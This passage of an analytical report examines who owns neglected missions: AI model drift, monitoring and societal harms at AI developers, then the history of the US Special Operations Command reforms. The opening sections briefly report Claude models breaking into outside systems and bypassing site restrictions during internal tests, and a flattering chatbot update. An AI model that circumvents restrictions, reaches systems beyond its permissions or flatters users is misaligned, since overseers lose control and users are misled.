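Nobody had changed the model and no customer was using it, so this is only loosely a case of drift. But the delay is worrying because the activity was Anthropic's own, so customer privacy could hardly have been the obstacle. The company could also search its records. On September 9, it had published the results of a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, carried out after it found that Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. That search was for much more serious behavior, however, and searching after an incident does not replace having someone check routinely.

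In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Someone at Anthropic clearly had the authority to act once the problem was known.

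### Monitoring, enforcement and rollback

Developers can do a lot after they release a model. Misuse has the clearest owner, since enforcement teams can close accounts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on hackers and scammers they have caught. Developers can also roll back a model, as OpenAI did when it took about a day to replace one used by a large share of its customers.

Developers have also expanded their monitoring of models' own behavior, as OpenAI has with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic runs automated checks for misbehavior. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a reader's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that these checks found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of its responses. This is reassuring about any single response, but a rate just under 0.01 percent would still mean almost 100 cases per million responses.

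These tools cover some kinds of drift much better than others. Enforcement applies only when someone breaks a rule, and monitoring mostly catches what its designers thought to look for. Rollback helps only when the developer caused the change, because restoring an earlier version of the model won't undo a new habit among its users. More staff might not be enough either, since Anthropic considers it an open research problem to build alignment tests that represent how a model behaves in actual use.

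### Should deployers own the problem?

Responsibility for a model's behavior after release may belong with deployers, the organizations that put it to use, rather than with its developer. A hospital that uses a model to help sort patients by urgency is a deployer. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, a forum essay by a cybersecurity specialist at a software company, argues that every such organization needs its own people responsible for safety. The essay treats safety as a relationship between a system and its surroundings, which a developer can't fully establish before release.

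The main evidence comes from older industries. Airlines must have staff who manage safety even though Boeing and Airbus build the planes. US banking regulators issued guidance in 2011 that makes a bank responsible for the risks of the mathematical models it uses, even if somebody else built them. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an earlier version, makes the same point about medical devices: "The device maker cannot see your patients; the hospital can." Under the EU's AI Act, developers and deployers have separate duties, and those who use AI for high-risk purposes are expected to monitor it.

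This argument is persuasive about who can notice a problem. A hospital could keep a set of its own difficult cases and regularly test the model on them, which no developer could do as well. If customers run a model through a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock, the developer may not see how they use it at all.

But the hospital can't inspect the model's internals or retrain it. It may not even know that the model has changed. OpenAI did not proactively announce the flattering update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes left out important information. Customers who noticed Claude's worse answers in 2025 had no way to find a routing error inside Anthropic's systems. The essay concedes that developers have access to the model's internals and the broadest view of attacks across customers.

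Many deployers also aren't ready to take responsibility for a model's behavior. According to banking figures cited in the essay, 70 percent of firms used AI agents to some extent, but fewer than 12 percent described their AI governance as well-defined and resourced. Giving those firms sole responsibility would probably just move the orphan mission to a different organization.

Dividing the duties seems more workable. Deployers would test the model in their own setting, keep records and report problems, while developers would announce changes, investigate the reports and repair the model. The older industries in the essay rely on a similar exchange, since a hospital's report about a faulty device is of little use unless the manufacturer acts on it. The argument for holding deployers responsible also doesn't excuse the developers in the cases from OpenAI and Philadelphia, because they were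 also the deployers. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, and Anthropic was using its own model.

### Which kinds of drift have an owner?

Changes that the developer makes come closest to having an owner. The teams that make them can also reverse them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised stricter checks. Scoring drift as a single problem with no release gate was too crude, because a retrained model does go through a launch process. Ownership is still partial because OpenAI's promise covers the behavior of new versions and Anthropic's covers the quality of Claude Code, but neither commits the company to repeat its tests for biological or cyber capabilities whenever a model gets a new tool.

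Ownership of a new use depends on whether it breaks a rule. Enforcement teams own misuse, but permitted uses that turn out to be risky tend to get attention late. For example, the update had already failed when OpenAI said personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

Drift over long conversations is the problem with the least clear owner. OpenAI had people studying emotional reliance in 2025, but their work was not part of the decision to launch. The company then added tests for flattery but did not say whether they would cover long conversations or users with stored memories.

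## Who is responsible for harm to society at large?

When a chatbot harms a customer by flattering them for weeks, the developer at least has the records. Developers have much less evidence to work with for other harms. AI could put people out of work, fill public debate with machine-written arguments, make people emotionally dependent, or concentrate power in a few companies and governments. Societal harm had the highest total on the six warning signs, and no team is likely to volunteer to take it on.

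Suppose an insurance company uses a model to answer its customers' letters and then lays off half its clerks. Every letter may be accurate and polite. A tester could read all of them and find nothing to report, because the harm comes from how many letters the model writes and the layoffs that follow. Similarly, millions of persuasive essays from a handful of models could change what a country believes, even if each essay is ordinary speech.

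The developer is unlikely to hear a complaint, because the insurer is pleased and the clerks have no contract with the developer. Emotional dependence is a partial exception because it harms the user, but she may enjoy the conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others, so a company that relied on user ratings would have a reason to encourage such conversations.

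The remedy may also be to sell less. A developer that fixes a jailbreak ends up with a better product, but to save the clerks' jobs it would have to turn the insurer away, and a competitor would probably take the order. In 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, while his company, Anthropic, kept selling models that do office work. Withdrawing from the market might not have saved many jobs, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. Still, an employee assigned to prevent job losses would have to argue for giving up revenue, and might save few jobs even by winning the argument.

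### Anthropic's search for "inconvenient truths"

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is the best-known team studying these problems. The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* reported that the team had no direct equivalent at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors. Deep Ganguli, who built the team, described his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have incentives not to publicize, and telling them to Anthropic's leaders and the public. According to the same profile, the team had nine of the company's more than 2,000 people in late 2025.

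The team has produced a lot for its size. Its early papers covered persuasion, elections and discrimination. More recently, it asked nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI and analyzed millions of interactions to see how much independence people give to agents. It also ran a pilot that gave outside researchers aggregate data on how people use Claude. A separate economics team regularly publishes data on the tasks people use Claude for and studies the effect on jobs.

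There is less evidence that this research changes products. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes turning the team's findings into changes to Claude's behavior, new evaluations and product improvements. A summary of *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), an episode of Decoder with Nilay Patel, says the team struggles to ensure its findings directly influence product development. Both accounts could be true, because a team can influence some decisions without being guaranteed a say in others.

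One well-documented success is Clio, a tool that groups and summarizes conversations so that staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. When Anthropic introduced it in 2024, the company described how Clio had exposed a network of accounts using Claude to write search-engine spam. The enforcement team removed the accounts. The research had an effect because another team already had a relevant rule and the power to enforce it, whereas no such rule exists for a customer that replaces its clerks with AI.

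In March 2026, Anthropic combined Societal Impacts, its economics team and the Frontier Red Team in the new Anthropic Institute. The institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, though some of them work on dangerous capabilities in the red team. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the institute, which should help its findings reach senior management. Anthropic also hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect the economics research to model training.

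Hitzig's job is the clearest link so far between studying a societal harm and changing the model. But Anthropic says the institute exists to tell the world what it learns and to work with outsiders, and promises only that its findings will "inform" how the company acts. This makes the institute a credible owner of the research, but it doesn't give anyone there the power to delay a product because of its effect on employment.

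### OpenAI's advisers and explainers

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team had a subject almost as broad. It advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the company was dissolving the team. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, they broke up the team even though they agreed that the problem it advised on was important.

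Brundage left because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent of the industry. OpenAI said it supported his decision and that he could have a wider impact outside the company. These reasons explain his departure better than they explain the end of the team. The team's members moved to other teams, and its economic researchers had already gone to work under a new chief economist, so someone was still responsible for at least the study of jobs.

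Some of those economists came to doubt their independence. WIRED reported in December 2025 that one of them, Tom Cunningham, had left after telling colleagues about a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. Kwon's point is a reasonable argument for giving someone authority over the harm but a poor reason to publish less about it.

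OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024. In early 2026, it disbanded the team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Reports disagree about the team's work. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* connected it with technical research on making AI follow human intent. OpenAI called the team "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. The company said that the team's former members were doing similar work elsewhere and that such reorganizations were routine at a fast-moving company.

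OpenAI's description makes the closure less alarming, because a team that explains a mission has little power to enforce it. It also means that Mission Alignment never had much ownership of the problem. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist to study how the world will change in response to AI. He left in July 2026, and AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not named a successor. In August, the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

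These changes are not strong evidence that OpenAI singled out societal harm for neglect. It also dissolved Superalignment, a technical team, in 2024. It disputes a report that it disbanded Preparedness, which tests for catastrophic risks, as TNW noted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). But people with broad jobs such as "readiness" or "mission" have an extra problem when a company reorganizes, because they have no test to run before the next launch and it can go ahead without them.

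### Google's responsibility team changes departments

Google's responsibility team was much larger, at about 90 people. In August 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving it out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Someone is usually responsible for the first kind of testing, but often no one is responsible for psychological harm.

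Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Employees also worried about their ability to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models, as DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

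Google had given the opposite reason for an earlier move. In April 2024, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced in *Building for our AI future* that Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined a central trust and safety group. He said the changes would create clearer accountability at every level. Working near the engineers and coordinating across products are both useful, and a company may have to give up some of one to get the other. But the 2024 argument for working near the engineers still applies, since testers who see a model late have less chance of changing it.

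A smaller ethics team had made a similar move. Google's Responsible Innovation team, its main internal ethics watchdog, joined the compliance unit of global affairs in 2022. Google said this would centralize governance across its products, while some members feared that they would protect Google more than its users, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. By early 2024 the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson promised that the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to OODA Loop's summary of the report. One case with anonymous critics can't show what will happen to the larger team, but it makes the fears about that team easier to understand.

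A popular remedy, which Barkett and colleagues recommended, is to have safety staff report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. The move to global affairs does that, but global affairs has pressures of its own. A department that defends Google to governments may not welcome a finding that Gemini makes some users lonelier. To be independent, the team would need protection from both the people who launch the model and the people who defend it, and it would still need access to the model.

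### Three ways to treat persuasion

Companies can acknowledge a harm without making anyone responsible for it, as 85 percent of the large listed developers did with discrimination. A safety framework can go further by tying a named harm to a check that a model must pass before release. Three leading developers treated persuasion differently from one another, which makes it a useful test case.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI could not deploy a model that still scored "high" in any category after safeguards. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" on persuasion and "low" on everything else. Somebody therefore had to run the persuasion tests, and a bad result could in principle have stopped a launch.

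In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked. Under its new framework, it tracked a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria are sensible for catastrophes, but a gradual decline in public debate would probably not meet them, however bad it eventually became.

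The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Staff still worked on the problem, but launches no longer depended on a persuasion score. Enforcement staff can do little about a model that is itself very persuasive.

OpenAI finished releasing its flattering GPT-4o update later that month. The old persuasion category could have blocked a release, but it probably wouldn't have blocked this one, because the tests on GPT-4o had measured whether it changed people's political opinions rather than whether it flattered them.

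Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because the capability was not yet well enough understood. Earlier that year, its researchers had published a method for measuring how persuasive Claude was.

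Regulation may explain part of the difference. An EU code of practice published in July 2025 required companies that signed it to assess harmful manipulation, and Google signed. OpenAI also signed, after removing persuasion from its own framework, so it may have had to assess manipulation anyway. The warning signs alone can't explain why three companies with similar products made different decisions. Krasner's view that neglect reflects the leader's priorities fits this case better.

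The usefulness of Google's threshold will depend on the people who test for it. The team that studies the psychological effects of Google's chatbots has relevant expertise, but it is now moving away from the engineers who build them.

### Did lawsuits give youth safety an owner?

Companies have acted faster on emotional dependence among young people than on most societal harms. The usual explanation is that families sued, and the order of events partly supports it.

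In an early case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company announced new protections for minors the same day and a separate model for teenagers that December. In November 2025 it stopped letting anyone under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, a rare example of a company selling less to reduce a harm. It had already hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy in the six months before the lawsuit, so the suit couldn't have caused those hires, although the boy's death, or the fear of a suit, might have.

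The sequence at OpenAI is similarly mixed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By July 2025 | OpenAI hires a psychiatrist to help study the effects of its products |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI announces reminders to take breaks, and says it is assembling advisers on mental health and youth development |
| August 26, 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI; the company says parental controls are coming soon |
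| September 11, 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission orders OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI says it will add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages so that it can apply protections to probable minors |

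OpenAI had started to hire and consult specialists before the Raines sued, so its interest in the problem predated the lawsuit. The biggest product changes came after the suit, and parental controls arrived within five weeks. The suit probably sped up these changes, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the regulators, senators and journalists who were pressing the company at the same time.

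The Raines' complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If the complaint is accurate, the company had a way to notice the danger but had not given anyone the job of acting on it. The October change was therefore especially important, because it made emotional reliance part of preparing a model for release. OpenAI did not say how bad a result would have to be to delay a launch.

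Lawsuits can turn a harm into something like a product fault, with engineers to fix it, but only if the harm has an identifiable victim. They are much less likely to do this for other societal harms. The Raines could point to their son, a record of his conversations and a product that they could argue was defective. A laid-off clerk would struggle to show which model led to his layoff, and the model would have been working as intended. Nobody could identify the victims of a slow decline in public debate.

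### Should governments own these harms instead?

There is a good case that companies should not be in charge of managing most harms to society. How many jobs a country should give up for cheaper services is a political question, and nobody elected the heads of AI developers to answer it. Governments can tax the gains, pay unemployment benefits and retrain workers. They can also bind every company at once, so a cautious developer need not worry about losing customers to a competitor. A company that decided which political arguments were too persuasive would gain worrying influence over public debate. The case against leaving companies in charge is strongest when the harm is concentrated power, because the developer itself may have too much of it.

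The reply is that governments can't manage harms they can't observe. Anthropic says its institute has information that only the builders of frontier systems possess. Official statistics might show that an insurer employs fewer clerks, but not which of their tasks a model took over. Anthropic's pilot suggests that a company can share useful data without exposing individual conversations, but the company still decides what to share and when to stop.

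That matters because a company has reasons to withhold embarrassing results. Cunningham's complaint about OpenAI was partly about this, and Google's researchers on psychological effects will now belong to the organization that lobbies governments. A government that relied on voluntary publications could get few of the findings it most needed, even if companies published plenty of research.

The reply also has limits, because having the data doesn't give a company the right to decide how society should respond. Responsibility could reasonably differ by harm. The developer is largely responsible for emotional dependence, since it can change how its chatbot treats a lonely teenager. Responsibility for dealing with job losses falls largely on governments, but the developer would still need someone to measure those losses who is independent enough to publish bad news. Anthropic comes closest to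 having such a person, but its leaders could reassign the work at any time.

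## Did a command, a budget and a law rescue special operations?

In 1986, Congress set out to give special operations an owner that the Pentagon could not easily remove. Special operations are the raids, hostage rescues and guerrilla training that units such as the Army's Green Berets and the Navy's SEALs carry out. Congress ordered the Pentagon to create US Special Operations Command (USSOCOM) and a separate budget category for its forces. The Pentagon stalled, so Congress had to pass two more laws.

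The command now has about 70,000 people, and few would call special operations an orphan mission today. But the United States has fought two long wars that relied heavily on these forces, so not all of the growth is due to the law.

### From boom to bust

President Kennedy expanded special operations forces rapidly in the early 1960s because he expected more guerrilla wars. After Vietnam, the Pentagon turned its attention back to the Soviet Union, and the services cut these forces sharply. *The Impact of Congressional Legislation on United States Special Operations Capability* (Tomhave, 1989) gives some figures for the cuts. The Army disbanded four of its seven active Special Forces groups between 1969 and 1974. The Air Force got rid of 95 percent of its special operations aircraft. Representative Dan Daniel, a Virginia Democrat who became one of the main reformers, said that funding had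 also fallen by 95 percent.

*Military Roles and Missions* (Kurtz and Crerar, 2009) describes what was left of US special operations forces by 1980. Special Forces teams carried radios dating from late in the Second World War. The Navy had considered moving the SEALs into the reserves. Army officers regularly heard that a second tour in Special Forces would damage their careers. Each year the budget included money for better equipment, but it went unspent until the department used it to pay other bills. Special operations forces made up about 1 percent of the armed forces and received about 0.1 percent of the defense budget.

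Crerar, who wrote this part of the study, had a long career in Special Forces and relied mostly on the memories of people involved in the reform, so the account probably favors their side. The services also had a reason for their choices. They thought the one war that really mattered would be against the Soviet Union, and small commando teams seemed barely relevant to it. This fits Halperin's pattern, since special operations took people and money from each service's core mission and added little to it.

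### Desert One and Grenada

On April 24, 1980, US forces set out to rescue 53 Americans held hostage in Tehran. They abandoned the mission at Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert, where two aircraft then collided, killing eight men. The Pentagon had no permanent organization to plan such a mission, so it had assembled one from units that did not normally work together.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the services and their chairman) asked a panel under Admiral James Holloway to investigate. The Holloway report criticized the mission's command arrangements, its security and the inability of the services' units to work together. It recommended a standing task force for such missions and an advisory panel on special operations, and the Pentagon created both. Many special operators thought the report had missed the more basic problem of how little the services gave them.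 A standing task force could train the available crews together but could not make the Air Force buy them new aircraft.

Noel Koch, a civilian official in the Secretary's office, took up that problem in 1981. His calls went unanswered, letters were delayed, and the services moved promised money elsewhere. In October 1983, at Koch's request, Deputy Secretary Paul Thayer signed an order that mainly required the services to fund special operations adequately and to submit plans by March 1984 for fixing the shortfalls. Nobody had defined "adequately", so the services could evade the funding requirement. They produced the plans, and the Army's and Navy's led to real improvements. The Air Force's plan listed as improvements the aircraft programs that the Air Force had been resisting.

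One of those programs was the MC-130 Combat Talon, a transport plane for flying troops deep into hostile territory. The Reagan administration had made special operations a high priority, but the new MC-130s fell from 50th to 61st and then 65th in three successive five-year plans of the Air Force's airlift command.

The invasion of Grenada in October 1983 gave the reformers another example. Tomhave reports that eight of the ten purely special operations missions there succeeded. But Major General Richard Scholtes, who had led the special operations task force, later told Congress that conventional commanders had misused his troops and caused high casualties.

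In January 1984 the Pentagon set up a Joint Special Operations Agency, which commanded no special operations forces. It could coordinate and advise, much like the drone task force that Presley and Stinton described. Some members of Congress concluded that the department would never fix the problem by itself.

At a meeting with Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger in May 1986, Koch openly questioned the honesty of claims about an Army and Air Force helicopter plan. Weinberger soon agreed to divide Koch's special operations duties between two other officials, and Koch resigned. By then the reformers had enough support in Congress to continue without him, but his departure was a good argument for creating an advocate for special operations whose job did not depend on the Secretary's support.

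### What Congress put in the law

Senators William Cohen and Sam Nunn proposed a joint military command. Daniel wanted a civilian-led agency that would bypass the Joint Chiefs and keep the services out of its budget. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, led the opposition to both bills and offered a command under a three-star general. Congress insisted on a four-star officer, equal in rank to the other combatant commanders, because it wanted someone the services could not easily ignore.

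The final law, usually called the Nunn-Cohen amendment, combined the command proposed by the Senate with the budget category proposed by the House. It amended the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which had passed earlier that autumn and left equipment to the services. Cohen later told Defense Media Network's *SOCOM at 25* that Goldwater-Nichols "really did not deal with the issues" that had originally concerned him.

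Accounts differ on whether Nunn-Cohen became law in October or November 1986, probably because Congress put the provisions in both an appropriations act and the annual defense authorization act, which took effect on November 14.

| Part of the reform | Problem it addressed | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Four-star command | No senior officer was responsible for all the units | April 16, 1987, but the Navy kept control of its SEAL teams until March 1988 |
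| Separate budget category | The services diverted the money | October 1990 for some programs, October 1991 for all |
| Authority to buy equipment | The services put off modernization | A second law strengthened it in December 1987; a buying office was at work by early 1991 |
| Assistant secretary of defense | The Secretary could reassign the civilian advocate's duties | About 18 months after the law passed |

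The command brought together special operations units based in the United States, regardless of service. Its commander became responsible for their training, doctrine and readiness, and gained the right to monitor their officers' promotions. This only partly addressed the career problem, because the commander could not decide who was promoted.

The budget category is called Major Force Program 11. A major force program groups the budget lines that serve one purpose, whichever service spends the money. Before 1987, an official would have had to search the accounts of several services to find out what the country spent on special operations. A single category made the total visible and made it harder to move money out unnoticed.

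*Providing Resources for Special Operations Forces* (Giles, Altizer and Parker, 1989), a Logistics Management Institute study for the Defense Department, explains that the budget category pays for costs that exist only because a special operations unit exists. The services keep paying for shared costs such as recruiting and basic training. For example, the category pays for a sniper rifle that only special operations units use. If the Army decides to replace every pistol it owns, it also pays for the new ones its special operations soldiers get.

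The command may develop and buy "special operations-peculiar" equipment, such as the sniper rifle, but the Army still buys ordinary trucks, even when the command's budget pays for them. The command was the first combatant command to have its own budget and the power to buy equipment, which had been left to the services.

The new assistant secretary would supervise special operations policy and resources and argue for them among the Pentagon's civilian leaders. A general can also argue for a mission, but has less standing in disputes among politicians and their appointees.

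### Five years to get control of the money

The Pentagon activated the command on April 16, 1987, by closing Readiness Command, a headquarters in Florida, and reusing its buildings, staff positions and commander, General James Lindsay. Some reformers had wanted the new headquarters near Washington, closer to the budget decisions.

The services gave up their units slowly. USSOCOM (2007), the command's official history, says the Navy at first handed over only a training center, arguing that the SEAL teams belonged to its fleets. Weinberger ruled against the Navy in October 1987. The Defense Department left the assistant secretary's post empty, even after Congress had raised the number of assistant secretaries from 11 to 12 to make room for it. In December 1987 Congress ordered the Secretary of the Army to do the job until the Senate confirmed someone.

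The most important dispute was about money. In spring 1987 the services worked out which of their programs belonged in the new category, but they kept planning and spending the budget themselves. Some defense officials argued that the command should not submit its own budget plan. According to Kurtz and Crerar, officials also said the command lacked people who could prepare one and the department's computers could not handle an extra category.

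Some of this was legitimate. The command was short of budget staff, as its official history admits, and chose to take over gradually. It completed its first plan in 1988 but submitted it through the Air Force. Daniel and two colleagues in Congress had already complained to Weinberger in a March 1987 letter that the budget category was still missing. They saw it as the only tool for exposing "fiscal deceit and trickery".

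Congress stepped in twice more. A law in December 1987 gave the commander buying powers normally reserved for the civilian heads of the services. Another in September 1988 required him to submit his budget proposals directly to the Secretary of Defense. Nunn and Cohen added a statement to the Congressional Record that the commander would have "sole responsibility" for preparing the plan, so that nobody could claim to have misunderstood. On January 24, 1989, Deputy Secretary William Taft finally assigned the budget to the commander.

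The services still held the money when Giles and colleagues published their study two months later. They described the budget category as "managed piecemeal by the Services and Defense agencies" and estimated that it would fall $1.3 billion short through 1997. The services had provided roughly enough for 1989 and 1990, but much less for later years.

They had an innocent explanation for part of the gap. Special operations problems were small by the standards of a whole service, so the services had usually dealt with them as they arose instead of planning years ahead. The Navy, for example, had kept its special operations units' budget artificially low because it could easily top it up from the fleets' accounts. After a transfer, the command would inherit the low budget without the fleets' money. Giles and colleagues did not have the department's actual budget data, so their total is an estimate.

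They also found that the Secretary of Defense had certified to Congress that the category was complete but had never prepared the report meant to explain its contents. Without that report, Congress would have struggled to check what was in the category.

The command took control of some programs in October 1990 and the rest in October 1991, nearly five years after the original law. From then on, a new special operations aircraft competed for money with other special operations equipment rather than with everything else the Air Force's airlift command wanted. For most of the period between the law and the transfer, the mission had a four-star commander who could not control its budget. If Congress had stopped after creating the command, that arrangement might have lasted indefinitely.

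### How much did the law change?

Official and semi-official figures show large growth, but most of it came long after the law.

| Date | Personnel | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1980 | About 1 percent of the armed forces | About 0.1 percent of the defense budget |
| 2001, before September 11 | 33,000 | Just under $4 billion |
| 2011 | Close to 60,000 | $10.5 billion requested for 2012 |
| 2018 | About 70,000 | $13.6 billion requested for 2019 |
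| 2026 | About 70,000 | No total in the official overview |

The 2001 and 2018 personnel figures and the 2019 request come from the Federation of American Scientists (2018), and the earlier budget figure comes from the official history. The 2011 figures come from Feickert's report for Congress, *U.S. Special Operations Forces (SOF)* (2011). None of the budgets are adjusted for inflation.

About two million people were on active duty in 1980, so 1 percent would have been around 20,000. That number grew to 33,000 by 2001 while the rest of the military shrank, but part of the increase may come from a change of definition. In 1993, for example, the Secretary of Defense formally designated psychological operations and civil affairs units, many of them in the reserves, as special operations forces.

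Some of the recovery also began before the law. By 1983, the Army had restored more than 1,100 posts to its special operations units. In 1986, Armed Forces Journal put special operations at 0.3 percent of the defense budget, three times Crerar's figure for the start of the decade, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Crerar thought the services had made some of these improvements in the hope of avoiding legislation.

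The best evidence for the law comes from the 1990s, when the Pentagon was cutting back after the Cold War. General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended reducing the military by 25 percent, but USSOCOM's budget fell by a little over 6 percent after inflation from 1992 to 1997. Army special operations forces escaped the major cuts, according to the Army's own history of these years, *Maturing the MACOM, 1993-2001* (Tracy, 2026). After Vietnam, by contrast, they had lost most of their active groups.

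Demand explains part of the difference. The number of special operations rose by more than 51 percent over the same five years, with missions in Bosnia, Haiti and elsewhere, so the Pentagon might have protected these forces even without the law. But demand had also been rising in the early 1980s, as terrorism spread, and the services had kept diverting the money. By the 1990s the command controlled the budget, so the services could no longer do this without opposition.

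War caused most of the growth after September 2001. Admiral Eric Olson, the commander in 2011, said that since the attacks his command's manpower had nearly doubled, its budget had nearly tripled and its overseas deployments had quadrupled. The 1986 law can't explain that timing, but it probably helped the command use the money well, because a trained force and a buying office were already in place. Twenty years after Noel Koch had struggled to get his calls returned, officials in the Pentagon's major strategy review of 2005 and 2006 treated the command like a fifth service, and its deputy commander sat in the key meetings as an equal.

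The recovery in aircraft is harder to judge because Tomhave gives the cut after Vietnam only as a percentage. In 2011, Feickert counted more than 100 aircraft in the active flying units of the Air Force's special operations command. Some of its C-130 models averaged more than 40 years old, so about 20 years of protected funding had not fully replaced the Vietnam-era fleet.

*Special Operations Forces*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Silverstein, 1991), concluded that the command had passed its first major test in the Gulf War by rescuing pilots and sabotaging enemy command centers, though it still lacked enough air and sea transport. The war ended months before the command gained control of its whole budget, so much of the credit probably belongs to better training and the equipment bought under pressure in the 1980s.

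James Locher, a Senate staff member who helped write both Goldwater-Nichols and Nunn-Cohen, later assessed the reforms in a chapter of Dombrowski's collection *Naval Power in the Twenty-first Century* (2005). He gave Goldwater-Nichols an A for military operations and a D for the efficient use of resources. Because he was grading his own work, the D is more convincing than the A. The grades apply to the whole act, not special operations alone. But he recommended that every joint organization get a budget and the authority to buy equipment unique to joint operations, because depending on the services gave the services too much control. This would extend to other joint organizations what Nunn-Cohen had given USSOCOM.

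Tomhave, an Air Force officer, listed several faults in the law but judged its overall effect favorable after two years. He had less reason to be generous, because he studied the law partly from the viewpoint of the Air Force's airlift command, which was in dispute with USSOCOM.

### Disputes that the law left open

Tomhave's main example of a fault was an argument over 24 transport planes. The airlift command used them for special operations and ordinary cargo, and USSOCOM wanted to take them over. The airlift command refused because losing them would have cut the country's long-range and shorter-range airlift by about 2 percent each. The law assigned special operations units to the new command but did not say who should control ordinary forces that supported them. Tomhave thought the law had at first worsened the rivalry between the organizations.

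The command also depends on the services for people. Having its own budget category doesn't let it make the Army recruit more soldiers, and the Army has proposed reducing its special operations forces. In The Cipher Brief's *A Fight for the Future of US Special Operations Forces*, Mike Weimer, a Green Beret and the Army's most senior enlisted soldier, suggested that the service would probably not be discussing those cuts if it had the resources it needed, and linked the problem to recruiting. SOF News' *2026 SOF Imperatives by GSOF* (2026) reports that the Global SOF Foundation, an advocacy group, complained of flat budgets and rising demand and asked Congress for at least $24 billion a year. An advocacy group could be expected to ask for more money, but flat budgets would be consistent with the lack of growth in personnel since 2018.

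A new owner can also neglect some of its missions. In 1987, some supporters of psychological operations, which try to influence foreign audiences, feared that their units would do little better under USSOCOM than under the services. Lindsay promised that the command would protect them, and in 2006 the Pentagon planned to expand the Army's units by more than half. But the Congressional Research Service reports that the Army inactivated one of its psychological operations groups in September 2026. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the Army may only be reorganizing these units.

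USSOCOM had less success at first when it sought authority over other commands. After the 2001 attacks, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld wanted it to lead the military's campaign against terrorism, but the regional commanders were already running operations in their own areas. In January 2005 the combatant commanders voted eight to one against letting USSOCOM "synchronize" their plans, which would have let it compel them to cooperate. President Bush gave it the authority anyway that March, three and a half years after the attacks. A law and a budget had strengthened USSOCOM within its own mission, but it still needed the President to settle a dispute with commands of equal rank.

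### A weak civilian advocate

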